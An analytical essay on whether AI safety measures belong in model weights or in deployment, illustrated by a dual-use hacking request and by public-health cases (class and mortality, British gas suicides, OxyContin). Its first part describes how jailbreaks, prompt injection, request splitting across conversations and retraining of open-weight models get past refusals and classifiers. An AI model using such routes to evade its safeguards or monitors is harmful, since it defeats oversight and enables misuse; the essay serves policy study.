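# Should AI safety measures target the model or its deployment?

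## What model-level and deployment-level measures are

AI safety measures are the steps that developers, businesses and governments take to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether a user intends the harm or the system goes wrong. A model-level measure is built into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A deployment-level measure is in the software, rules and people around the model, and works only where someone runs it. Most commercial chatbots have both. The people who build, study and regulate AI disagree about which to rely on more, and work on one often takes effort away from the other.

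### One request and what stands in its way

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to examine a company's website for security weaknesses and explain how an intruder could exploit the worst one. The user might be a consultant whom the company hired to test its defences, or a thief. This is a dual-use request, meaning that its text is the same whether the purpose is legitimate or harmful. Assume too that the chatbot can run programs and visit websites on the user's behalf. Seven kinds of measure could affect what happens next, the first of which was applied long before the user typed the request.

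Developers begin by pretraining a model on an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. The model learns to predict text and acquires facts and skills along the way. Training data filtering removes some documents from the collection before pretraining. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) notes that a model cannot reproduce information missing from pretraining unless someone teaches it later or supplies it in the conversation. The second exception matters a lot for a chatbot with web access, because a search can bring the missing information into the conversation. The website request also shows how hard it is to choose what to remove. Most of the texts that explain how intruders get into websites also teach programmers how to keep them out, so a filter strict enough to hinder an intruder would leave the model a poor programmer.

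The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering training data seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. It also describes practical obstacles, including cost, misclassified content and the many languages used on the web. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that work on pretraining data has produced strong safeguards, but that web-scale collections are hard to curate.

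Alignment training follows pretraining and shapes how a model behaves, including what it refuses. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate sample answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. If the raters mark down answers that would help a burglar, the model becomes more likely to decline. Developers supplement this with adversarial training, in which they write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its refusals, and train the model to respond properly to them. They need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures. Machine unlearning, a related technique, is meant to suppress one ability in a finished model. Given the website request, a well-trained model might ask whether the user has the owner's permission, but it can't check the answer.

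If the model goes ahead, a safety classifier may still block the exchange. This is a separate system that reads the model's inputs or outputs and stops the dangerous ones, typically by scoring each text and blocking any that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more thieves but also more consultants.

Account checks can help establish who is typing, which neither the model nor the classifier can determine from the text. The company offering the chatbot may verify a user's identity or profession, reserve some functions for approved customers and close the accounts of people who abuse them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for instance, state that users who get around the company's rules or safeguards may lose access. With these checks, the consultant can gain access because the company has verified their employer, while the thief has to lie or take over someone else's account.

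Tool permissions determine which tools and systems the model can use. A chatbot that can only converse can describe a weakness, but one with a network connection could also try to exploit it. The operator can cut the connection, limit it to approved addresses or run the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps its actions from directly affecting anything outside. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a consumer version in which users of always-on agents define what an agent may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts. Such restrictions also make an agent less useful, since one that cannot reach the website cannot test it for the consultant.

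Monitoring covers what the other measures let through. Operators log conversations, actions and sometimes the model's written reasoning, and look for patterns that no single message reveals. A thief might split a request for help into harmless-looking questions spread over several conversations, which Bengio and colleagues list among the known ways around refusals. Someone who reviews the whole account is more likely to notice this than a classifier that reads one message at a time. An alert is of little use unless somebody can act on it quickly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and the output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable.

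Finally, the website's owner can require a second proof of identity at login, repair known weaknesses and keep backups offline. A thief with excellent instructions may then fail, or may do damage that the owner can undo within days. Bengio and colleagues treat such defences as part of societal resilience, which also includes screening DNA orders and teaching media literacy.

### The copying test

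To tell the two levels apart, ask whether the measure goes along when someone copies the weights to another computer.

| Measure | Goes along with the weights? | Who has to keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| Training data filtering | Yes | Nobody, once training ends |
| Alignment training | Yes | Nobody, once training ends |
| Safety classifier | No | Whoever hosts the model |
| Account checks | No | Whoever hosts the model or sells access to it |
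| Tool permissions | No | The operator or user of the agent |
| Monitoring | No | Whoever hosts the model |
| Defences in the outside world | No | Website owners, laboratories, governments and others near the harm |

The table lists the classifier as a deployment-level measure because it is a separate program that runs beside the model on the developer's computers. The developer often builds both and sells them as one product, so a customer who uses the model through the developer's website may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the weights or from the classifier. But someone who obtains only the weights gets a model without a classifier. Even if the developer also publishes the classifier, someone who steals the weights has no reason to run it.

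Businesses that build products on someone else's model face a milder version of the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that classifiers and end-user monitoring may also be relevant to these businesses when they configure their own deployments.

Alignment training stays with the weights when a model is copied, but anyone who holds a copy can undo it by retraining the model on harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run, and that a developer can neither recall the copies nor make anyone install a fix. A stolen closed model would be in a similar position, though they knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. Leaving harmful knowledge out of a model holds up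 better than training the model to refuse. They cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. The two model-level measures in the table therefore offer quite different levels of protection once an attacker has a copy.

Defences in the outside world are not built into the model's weights, but they remain just as effective when someone copies the model because they protect the potential targets directly. For example, a login that requires a second proof of identity hinders an intruder whether they used the developer's own chatbot, a stolen copy or no AI at all. The other four deployment-level measures work only if the intruder uses a copy that someone supervises.

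### What developers do and how well it works

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts current practice in much the same way but adds a governance level. It covers extreme misuse by people outside governments, particularly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It describes two model-level practices, pretraining data filtering and post-training techniques, and two deployment-level ones, monitoring and access control. It places a fifth practice, evaluation before deployment, at the governance level. An evaluation does not itself prevent misuse, but its results inform the developer's decisions about the terms of release and the design of the other safeguards. The survey leaves out the website owner's defences because it covers only what developers do.

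*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction. It treats model-level mitigations as a first line of defence and "system-level" measures, such as monitoring and access control, as a second.

Clifford writes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, that none of the available methods is wholly reliable. Bengio and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in more detail. On the model side, they find that developers still cannot fully prevent models from carrying out even well-known and overtly harmful actions, and they cite one initiative that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They also compare developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of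 attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell but stayed relatively high.

Measures outside the weights also have a mixed record. The same report rates content filters, its term for safety classifiers, as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. Human reviewers tend to trust an AI system more than it deserves, and cannot keep up with a chatbot that has millions of users. There is little concrete evidence about how well measures in the outside world work against AI-related harms. All of this describes models from 2025 and earlier, so the rates are out of date, though the reasons for failure have probably changed less.

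The usual response is defence in depth, which means stacking several imperfect measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the phrase for the company's own measures, which range from sandboxes during research to protections against misuse after release. If one jailbreak in ten gets past the model's refusals, one in ten gets past the classifier, and the two failures are independent, then one in a hundred gets past both. But if the same jailbreaks get past both layers, the figure stays at one in ten and the classifier adds no protection. Safety engineers call this a common mode failure. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, consider it a serious risk for AI, because two models trained on the same data will probably share limitations. It is a particular concern when a developer adapts the classifier from the model it guards.

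### Where safety lies

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies the setting in which people will use the model. The website request does not include the consultant's contract, so the model cannot take the contract into account, however it is trained. They conclude that defences against misuse must lie primarily outside models. They make an exception for a few kinds of content that are harmful however they are used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They do not consider aligning models useless, and they think their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse.

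Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some interventions make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment context. O'Keefe argued that finding the best place takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements excluding either level do not help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions, so the remaining disagreement is about the starting presumption. They expect a model-level defence against misuse to be the exception, while O'Keefe would look at each case without favouring either level. Open-weight models give O'Keefe's side some support. A copy on a private computer may have no classifier, account check or monitor around it, so defences elsewhere in the world would have to stop any misuse that the weights do not prevent.

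Systems engineers hold a position close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, based on an older literature. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson argues that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a whole system rather than any single component. For example, a thief could break into the website without any part of the technology malfunctioning, if the model answered accurately, the account was valid, the network tool worked as designed, and the owner had put off a repair.

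*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) applies Leveson's idea to the frameworks in which AI developers state which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, judged by society's values. Singhal thinks the frameworks provide something closer to security, which is the enforcement of a boundary set by its owner, in this case around one component. For example, a gun in a locked safe is secure, but a society is safe only when people do not shoot each other. The title refers to the mistaken belief that a system is safe because someone has installed a conscience in its most visible part.

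This is a fair complaint about the word "safety", but it is less helpful for deciding where to focus effort. Singhal accepts that model-level safeguards are necessary and leaves their effectiveness open as an empirical question. Singhal supports the complaint partly by observing that a flaw in the weights reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. That also favors model-level measures, because a repair to the weights reaches every deployment too, at least where the developer hosts the model.

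McDermid and colleagues, engineers at the University of York, divide safety work by where the analysis begins. Downstream safety, the traditional kind, assesses a product in its context of use. Developers of general-purpose models practise upstream safety. They measure capabilities, such as the ability to help with weapons or hacking, mostly without reference to any application, and refine the model in response. McDermid and colleagues use a humanoid robot to illustrate how safety measures depend on context. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory it mostly endangers the workers who service it, so the most important measure may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they begin.

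How to interpret a failure rate also depends on context. Traditional engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours, while jailbreak success rates in tests of AI models are in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues say this seems a very long way from acceptable, but they decline to give a verdict because the answer depends on what people use the model for. They would like the two traditions to inform each other. Model tests would identify the typical ways a model departs from what its makers intended, and engineers would work out what each departure could do in a car or a hospital.

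Their division does not match the copying test, because they count input filters as upstream safeguards even though copying the weights does not copy the filters. The word "upstream" can also mislead, since in public health it usually refers to the social conditions behind an illness, not to how a product is made.

How much harm a particular measure would prevent depends on how many of the harmful acts pass through the point where it operates, and on how many of the people it stops will find another way. A developer or government can't determine that amount from any of these positions. Public health has long faced a similar choice between addressing the immediate causes of disease and the social conditions behind them. For AI, the cases have to show when changing the model prevents more harm, when changing its deployment does, and when neither prevents it.

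## Why social class keeps predicting who dies early

In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin argued that lower-class Americans were no more likely to develop disease than anyone else. Nineteenth-century physicians had blamed the illnesses of the poor on bad housing, sanitation and working conditions. Since then diphtheria, measles, typhoid and tuberculosis had become far less common, and poor people had gained better access to doctors. Kadushin expected the factors linking class to exposure to disease to "become more and more equal for all social classes" as sanitation improved, mass immunisation spread and more parents read Dr Spock's advice on child care. If he was right, public health could deal with the immediate causes of disease without changing the class structure.

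The class gap in mortality was still wide in 2005. Among American men aged 25 to 64, those with fewer than twelve years of schooling died at an age-adjusted rate of 821 per 100,000, compared with 249 for those with more than twelve. For women the rates were 472 and 165. *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities* (Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, 2010) cites these figures and notes that class differences in mortality also persisted after Britain created its National Health Service.

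Kadushin reasoned correctly that if class affects health only through dirty water, crowded housing and missed vaccinations, then dealing with all three must remove its effect. Link and Phelan (1995), in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, remark that most people take this kind of reasoning for granted. But the factors connecting class with disease changed, and by the time Adler and colleagues reviewed the research in 1994, they included smoking, exercise and diet. Before the 1960s nobody had evidence that poorer people smoked more. Then better-off people gave up cigarettes, or never started, and a difference appeared. Deaths from heart disease also fell fastest among the better off, who heard about the risks sooner and found it easier to change their habits.

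Link and Phelan thought it far more likely that Kadushin's prediction failed because of a deeper process than because he had the bad luck to write just before new risks were discovered. They expected anyone who repeated the prediction from the current list of risk factors to be wrong again.

### How the gap renews itself

Smoking is a proximal cause of lung cancer, meaning one close to the illness in the causal chain. Link and Phelan complain that research on proximal causes tends to ignore whatever puts people "at risk of risks". A homeless woman who sells sex to survive may know exactly how HIV spreads and still be unable to refuse a client. They also blame cuts in American meat inspection during the 1980s for leaving families to protect themselves from contaminated meat by washing their chopping boards.

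Their main claim is that socioeconomic status, a person's standing in education, income and occupation, is a fundamental cause of disease. A fundamental cause keeps producing an outcome through new mechanisms when people block the old ones, because it governs access to resources that are useful in many situations.

Higher status brings money, knowledge, power, prestige and helpful social connections. Phelan and colleagues call these flexible resources because people can use them against almost any threat. During a cholera epidemic, a rich family can stay away from the worst districts, and a rich town can keep infected people out. Where heart disease is the main danger, the same family can eat well, exercise and find a good cardiologist. In their account, flexible resources therefore reduce many risk factors at once, and through them many diseases. This fits the finding that low status was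 associated with higher mortality in all 14 major categories of the international classification of causes of death.

The gap persists because whenever one danger recedes or doctors invent a treatment, people with more resources are again in the best position to avoid the remaining dangers and get the treatment. For example, once screening tests for breast and cervical cancer existed, American women with more education and income were more likely to be screened, so a medical advance created a new connection between class and survival.

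Much of this happens without anyone planning it. A family that can afford an expensive neighbourhood also gets less pollution, traffic and crime, and better clinics and food shops, which Phelan and colleagues call a "package deal". A well-paid job may also bring good health insurance. Habits within a group matter too. Phelan and colleagues observe that meetings at their school of public health, at Columbia University, nearly always have several kinds of fruit and hardly ever doughnuts, though the people who order the food seldom consider its effect on health.

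Link and Phelan state that the theory applies only if diseases, risks, knowledge about risks or treatments change over time. In a static system, with no new diseases or discoveries, the gap between classes would shrink as the known mechanisms were blocked, and Kadushin would have been right. They add that people have never faced such a situation in health. Applying the theory to another field, such as the misuse of AI, requires showing that the field also changes over time and that the same resources stay useful when it does.

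A fundamental cause need not be social. Link and Phelan suggest in a footnote that the immune system might qualify, since it protects against many diseases in many ways and would still do so if the diseases changed. They emphasise social conditions because they think these are often fundamental causes.

### What to ask of a health intervention

Link and Phelan draw three criteria from the theory for policymakers who have to decide whether to fund a health intervention.

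Any plan to change people's behaviour should identify what exposes them to the risk. If the evidence comes from an experiment, policymakers should also check that the intervention works outside it. An experimenter who assigns people a diet removes the influences that normally determine what they eat, including prices, working hours and the nearest shop. Those influences return when the experiment ends and may overwhelm the intervention.

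Policymakers should next consider how many diseases the intervention would affect, because a modest effect on many diseases can save more lives than a strong effect on one. If ten diseases each kill 1,000 people a year, a measure that cuts deaths from all ten by 3% saves 300 people a year, whereas one that cuts deaths from a single disease by 20% saves 200.

The remaining criterion is to be sceptical of interventions that claim to address a social condition but change only an intermediate factor. A programme that helps poor people stop smoking may prevent many cancers, but on this theory it will not stop poverty from shortening lives in some other way.

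Link and Phelan favour reducing inequality in resources, and they want health experts to assess policies on matters such as the minimum wage and housing. In 2010 Phelan and colleagues also recommended interventions that protect people whatever their resources. They prefer air bags to advice about seat belts, window guards in every high-rise flat to warnings that parents should watch their children, and folic acid in grain to supplements that pregnant women must remember to take. Such interventions can address even the most proximal causes. An air bag, for example, operates in the last moment before an injury. Its advantage is that passengers need no special knowledge, money or effort to benefit, once all cars have one.

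### Deaths that money cannot prevent

To test the theory, researchers need cases in which higher status brings no usable advantage. If flexible resources are what protect people, the gap in death rates should shrink in those cases. Another study showing that poor people die younger would not help, because that is the fact the theory is supposed to explain.

Phelan led a test of this kind, published in 2004 as *"Fundamental Causes" of Social Inequalities in Mortality*. Money and knowledge are of little use against a disease that nobody knows how to prevent or treat, so the test compared deaths by how preventable their causes were. Two physician-epidemiologists rated the causes, and the researchers applied those ratings to deaths in the National Longitudinal Mortality Study, which had followed 370,930 Americans for nine years. Status was significantly more strongly associated with death from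 highly preventable causes, such as lung cancer and ischaemic heart disease, than with death from less preventable ones, such as brain cancer and arrhythmias.

Tehranifar and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2009 with a more objective measure. They compared 53 kinds of cancer by the share of patients who survive five years. Differences in survival between white Americans and disadvantaged minorities were much larger for treatable cancers, such as breast and prostate cancer, than for those that kill most patients quickly, such as pancreatic cancer.

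These results are evidence against the idea that poverty raises every kind of mortality to the same degree, but they are weaker evidence about why the increase varies. Many preventable deaths result from smoking, and poorer people may smoke for reasons other than a lack of resources, such as stress or the habits of their friends.

Studies of change over time come closer to showing one mechanism replacing another. In 1954 most Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only a minority believed it, and belief did not visibly differ by education. Over the next 45 years, sharp differences by education developed in both the belief and smoking itself. Similarly, between 1976 and 2004, Americans with higher incomes went from having higher cholesterol than poorer Americans to having lower cholesterol, as statins, which were then expensive, came into wide use.

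The shift can also be quick. After the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, linked hormone replacement therapy to breast cancer, new cases among white women aged 50 and over fell steeply within two years. The rate hardly moved among black women of the same age, who had used the therapy less and so had less to gain from stopping. A later analysis found the decline only among white women in high-income counties, and only in the type of tumour the hormones were most likely to affect.

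In 2008, Glied and Lleras-Muney tested the theory on a comprehensive set of diseases in two separate American data sets. This met the possible objection that the theory's supporters had picked favourable examples. They measured medical progress by how fast mortality had declined and by the number of drugs approved for each disease. Differences by education grew more for diseases where progress had been greater.

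### Where Europe does not fit

Most of that evidence is American. Mackenbach, Kulhánová and colleagues (2014), in *Variations in the relation between education and cause-specific mortality*, tested the theory on 19 populations in 16 European countries. They sorted 24 causes of death into those that changes in behaviour, medical care or injury prevention could reduce and those that were largely non-preventable. Differences in mortality by education were generally larger for the preventable causes. But among women they were no larger for injuries than for non-preventable causes. In Southern Europe the contrast between the two groups was small or absent, although resources there are very unequal.

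Mackenbach, Looman and colleagues (2017), in *"Fundamental causes" of inequalities in mortality*, then looked at how mortality changed between 1980 and 2010. They had records of more than 7.5 million deaths in 20 populations, covering ages 35 to 79 and 22 specific causes. They derived four predictions from the theory and later work on it. In the table, a case is a change in mortality from one cause, among men or women in one population, between two observations.

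| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| When mortality falls, it falls faster among the highly educated | True in 69% of 1,021 cases |
| When mortality rises, it rises less among the highly educated | True in 46% of 418 cases |
| Differences in the speed of decline are larger for preventable causes | Supported, most clearly for causes that depend on behaviour |
| Differences are larger where incomes are more unequal | Not supported |

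In the third result, mortality from causes that depend on behaviour rose by 0.80% a year among the least educated and fell by 0.93% a year among the most educated. Both groups lived in the same countries, with the same scientific knowledge in circulation.

Link and Phelan's original theory did not include the second prediction, so its failure matters less than it might seem. Still, if resources help people avoid dangers, they should also help against new ones. Mackenbach and colleagues suggest that educated people are often the first to take up new habits, including harmful ones, as happened with smoking. Other researchers call such effects countervailing mechanisms, since they work against the usual advantage. People may also pursue status at the expense of health, for example by neglecting their diabetes for their career. These explanations are plausible, but Phelan and colleagues acknowledge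 that if researchers bring in countervailing mechanisms only after a prediction fails, it becomes hard to see what could refute the theory.

The result on income fits the theory less well. The Czech Republic had small income inequalities but large differences by education in how fast mortality fell, while Spain had the reverse. Mackenbach and colleagues conclude that in modern Europe a lack of material resources is unlikely to be the main obstacle to good health, and they propose that knowledge, social connections or cultural capital may matter more. Their proposal would preserve the theory, but a theory in which any of five resources may be the one that matters is much harder to test than one based on income alone.

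They also note that less educated drivers wear seat belts less often, although every car has them. This difference does not seem to involve resources. People may differ in how much they value their future health, they may benefit from what their neighbours do, or hospitals and schools may treat them differently. Any of these could sustain the gap in early deaths, and in national death records they are hard to separate from the deliberate use of resources.

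By providing universal health care, the NHS should in principle weaken the link between class and deaths that doctors can prevent. *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland*, which covers 1991 to 2010, reports that relative inequality in such deaths was not significantly different from relative inequality in deaths from all causes. The gap persisted despite free care, but the result does not clearly show the larger gap in preventable deaths that fundamental cause theory would predict.

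### Monks and Swedish villagers

In *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks*, Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy (2024) studied 2,421 German monks born between 1840 and 1959, because the monks differed in status but lived in much the same way. Padres had university degrees in theology and often held leading positions. Brothers generally had less education and worked as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers. All had the same housing, similar food, equal access to medical care and a community that looked after them.

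The researchers divided the monks into six groups by date of birth and compared survival from age 30. They found no statistically significant difference between padres and brothers in any group. In earlier research, less educated monks lived longer than their counterparts outside, while the padres lived about as long as highly educated men outside. This suggests that harm to the padres from monastic life does not explain the result.

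Some of the groups were too small to establish much. The oldest contained only 58 monks, and its padres died on average 6.5 years later than its brothers. The youngest had only 18 deaths. The best evidence comes from the 890 monks born between 1900 and 1919, whose brothers died at 75.1 on average and padres at 74.1. Monasteries also turned away seriously ill applicants, and none of the brothers had to work in coal mines.

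Schmitz and colleagues read the result as support for fundamental cause theory, but the support is limited because monasteries equalised the proximal causes along with the resources. The result also fits Kadushin's view that equal conditions would produce equal health. The length of the period is stronger evidence, because the main causes of death changed greatly over these generations and no lasting gap appeared among men whose way of life remained equal throughout.

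Long-term evidence from Sweden conflicts with Phelan and colleagues' claim that class inequalities in mortality have persisted at similar levels since at least the early nineteenth century. In *When Did the Health Gradient Emerge?*, Bengtsson, Dribe and Helgertz (2020) followed people in five parishes of southern Sweden from 1813 to 2015, adding the port of Landskrona from 1922. They found no systematic class gap in adult mortality until after 1950 for women and after 1970 for men. The gap appeared while Sweden was building a modern welfare state with universal health care.

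That is hard to reconcile with a gap that has always existed, but it fits better with the mechanism behind the theory. Clouston and colleagues have proposed a version of the theory in which each disease goes through stages. While nobody knows how to prevent the disease, class makes little difference. Once people learn how, those of higher status use the knowledge first and a gap opens, which may narrow again as everyone else catches up. On this account, the Swedish villagers of 1850 were equal partly because even the richest could do little about the infections that killed adults. Effective measures did not always create a gap. Sweden made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1816, and historians have found no pronounced class differences in who received it.

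### Fewer deaths and a wider gap

Fundamental cause theory concerns how harm is distributed between groups, not the total amount. In the 2017 European study, mortality fell by an average of 2.49% a year among the most educated, 1.83% in the middle group and 1.34% among the least educated. If annual deaths per 100,000 people started at 100 among the most educated and 200 among the least educated, they would fall to about 47 and 133 after thirty years at these rates.

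Death rates fell so much in both groups over the thirty years that a great many people are alive who would otherwise have died. The least educated were twice as likely to die at the start and 2.8 times as likely at the end, so the relative gap widened. But the absolute gap narrowed, from 100 deaths per 100,000 to about 86. A politician could truthfully call the period a success or a failure for equality, depending on which gap they cited.

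A proximal measure can therefore do a lot of good and leave the gap intact. Link and Phelan accept that acting on proximal risks can improve public health. It can also narrow the gap when a disease already falls mainly on poor people, which Phelan and colleagues call a "give back" effect. If a treatment kept smoking from causing fatal heart disease, richer smokers might get it first, but poor people would still gain more overall because so many more of them smoke.

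How a measure reaches people matters too. After Jonas Salk developed a polio vaccine, better-off Americans were at first more likely to receive it. The authorities soon distributed it to the whole population, and both polio and the inequality almost disappeared. The Pap test for cervical cancer has existed since the 1940s, but access still depends on a woman's resources.

A developer choosing between two AI safety measures usually wants to know how much total harm each would prevent. Fundamental cause theory does not imply that the measure closer to the harm will prevent less. When a new mechanism replaces an old one in public health, the difference between groups returns, but the total number of deaths may still fall. To argue that blocking one route to misuse leaves total harm unchanged, one would need evidence of displacement, the share of blocked harmful acts that people carry out another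 way, which death rates by social class do not measure.

A famous dispute in the history of medicine was about why overall mortality fell. Thomas McKeown, a physician and historian of population, argued from the 1950s onwards that the population of industrial countries had grown since the late eighteenth century because fewer people died of infectious disease. He gave most of the credit to economic growth, which had allowed people to eat better. He argued that medical treatment could not have been responsible, since most of it arrived after mortality had begun to fall. Sanitation had helped against waterborne diseases such as cholera, but he calculated that these accounted for only a small part of the decline, and airborne diseases such as tuberculosis for most of it.

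Colgrove (2002), in *The McKeown thesis*, describes how historians challenged this argument. In 1981 Wrigley and Schofield used English parish registers from the sixteenth century onward to show that the population had grown mainly because births increased. In 1988 Simon Szreter reanalysed McKeown's figures and found that he had confused tuberculosis with bronchitis and pneumonia in the death records. Szreter argued that clean water and milk supplies had mattered much more than McKeown allowed, and that rapid urban growth had made matters worse by crowding people into badly built housing. In 2005 Grundy gave *The McKeown debate* the subtitle "time for burial", but most historians still accept that curative medicine did little to reduce mortality before the middle of the twentieth century.

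Link and Phelan were explaining why some people benefit more than others when mortality falls, not why total mortality falls, so this is not a serious problem for their theory. If deliberate measures such as clean water saved most of the lives, it matters even more who got clean water first. Their theory would have had more trouble if no deliberate measure had worked, because people could not then have used their resources to protect themselves.

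McKeown wanted medicine to pay more attention to the conditions in which people live. As Colgrove recounts, others used his thesis to justify spending less on health services, arguing that economic growth would lower mortality. Even if they had been right about total mortality, growth would not necessarily have narrowed the gap between classes, since it can make everyone richer without making them more equal.

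## What British gas, OxyContin and cash payments show

In 1963, 5,714 people in England and Wales died by suicide, 40% of them from household gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide, and by 1975 almost nobody died this way. The annual total had fallen to 3,693, so not everyone who would have used gas switched to another method. Suicides fell even though the change did nothing about despair, illness or loneliness, and while they kept increasing in most other European countries. In *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, the criminologists Clarke and Mayhew (1988) considered this the clearest evidence yet that blocking an opportunity can prevent even a deeply motivated act.

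Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, had already looked for other explanations in the records for 1960 to 1971. Suicides by gas fell among men and women of every age group, in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas supply. Kreitman considered whether a revision of the international classification of diseases could have distorted the figures, and doubted that better psychiatric services or voluntary agencies could have produced such a pattern. It seemed likely that the fall in carbon monoxide had caused the fall in suicides by gas. But suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups, so some people may have used another method instead.

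### How to count what a measure prevents

Suppose that without a measure people would carry out H harmful acts a year. Only some of these acts pass through the point where the measure operates. That share is its coverage, c, so the measure can reach H × c acts. It blocks a share b of them, which makes H × c × b. With displacement d, H × c × b × d of the blocked acts happen after all, by other means. Subtracting these from the number blocked gives:

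harm averted = H × c × b × (1 − d)

Because the formula multiplies its terms, a single low value limits the result. A measure that covers 5% of harmful acts can prevent at most 5% of them, even if it works perfectly, and one that covers every act prevents nothing if everyone it stops finds another way to do the harm.

England and Wales had 5,714 suicides in 1963 (H). Gas accounted for about 40% of them (c = 0.4), and the safer gas supply blocked nearly all of those (b close to 1), which is about 2,290 deaths a year. The annual total fell by 2,021. If nothing else affected the number of suicides, 1 − d was about 0.88, meaning that about 12% of the blocked deaths were displaced to other methods.

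Suicides were increasing elsewhere in Europe, so some of the additional deaths by other methods would probably have happened anyway, which would put displacement below 12%. But *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, includes a different before-and-after comparison in which suicides by other methods rose by 28%. If displacement caused that entire rise, d would be roughly 40%, and the safer gas would still have prevented about 1,300 deaths a year.

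The same arithmetic gives a much worse result in Scotland. Between 1962 and 1975, suicides by gas fell from 4.21 to 0.21 per 100,000 people, but the overall rate fell only from 9.10 to 8.16. That implies displacement of about 77%. Clarke and Mayhew (1989) concluded in *Crime as Opportunity* that the effect only seemed weak in Scotland and the Netherlands because suicides by other methods were rising there at the same time, for reasons unconnected with the gas supply.

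Data from Northern Ireland support their caution. The overall suicide rate there rose from 5.42 per 100,000 in 1964 to 9.69 in 1988, although gas had accounted for only 2.06 at the start. Suicides by other methods rose by three times the number of deaths blocked, which is more than substitution can explain. Something else was raising the rate, and over such a long period it could easily have done so in Scotland too. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, compares 13 countries. Suicides by other methods rose in eight of them, fell in two and did not change in three. Some displacement may therefore be common, but a rise in other methods does not establish it. To estimate d, researchers need some idea of what would have happened without the measure.

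### A pill that was harder to misuse

OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone that releases its dose over twelve hours. People could get the whole dose at once by tampering with the pill, which made addiction and fatal overdose more likely. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original pill and, without public notice, began shipping one that was much harder to tamper with. Patients who took the new pill as prescribed got the same pain relief. Because the protection was built into the pill, it went wherever the pill went, much as a model-level safety measure goes wherever the model's weights go.

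Fewer people misused OxyContin as a result. In a national survey, reported misuse fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. But deaths involving heroin, which had been fairly steady for a decade, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people over the same four years.

Around the time the new pill was introduced, states were also setting up databases to monitor prescriptions, and Florida was closing clinics that had handed out opioids freely. To separate the pill's effect from these other changes, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states. They reasoned that if the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, and this share had almost no correlation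 with a state's heroin deaths. Afterwards, heroin deaths rose more in the states with more misuse. By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

Alpert and colleagues found the same result when they left out Florida and when they controlled for the monitoring databases. If broader opioid policies had caused the rise in heroin deaths, one would expect general painkiller misuse to predict it, but it did not. Heroin prices also changed no differently in the worst-affected states than elsewhere. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the national heroin death rate would have risen by 21% between 2010 and 2013 without the new pill, rather than the actual 101%, which means the pill accounts for as much as 80% of the growth. This estimate is less secure than the comparison between real states because they had to extrapolate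 to a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used a statistical test on monthly data to find the month in which each trend most probably changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, the month of the switch to the new pill, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the US Drug Enforcement Administration tracks showed a similar downturn that quarter. They found no reduction in combined heroin and opioid deaths, and concluded that a heroin death had replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented.

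Alpert and colleagues also found no net fall in overdose deaths, but their estimates are imprecise enough to allow a modest rise or fall. The evidence that the new pill increased heroin deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence that the gains and losses cancelled out exactly.

### Why one measure saved lives and the other did not

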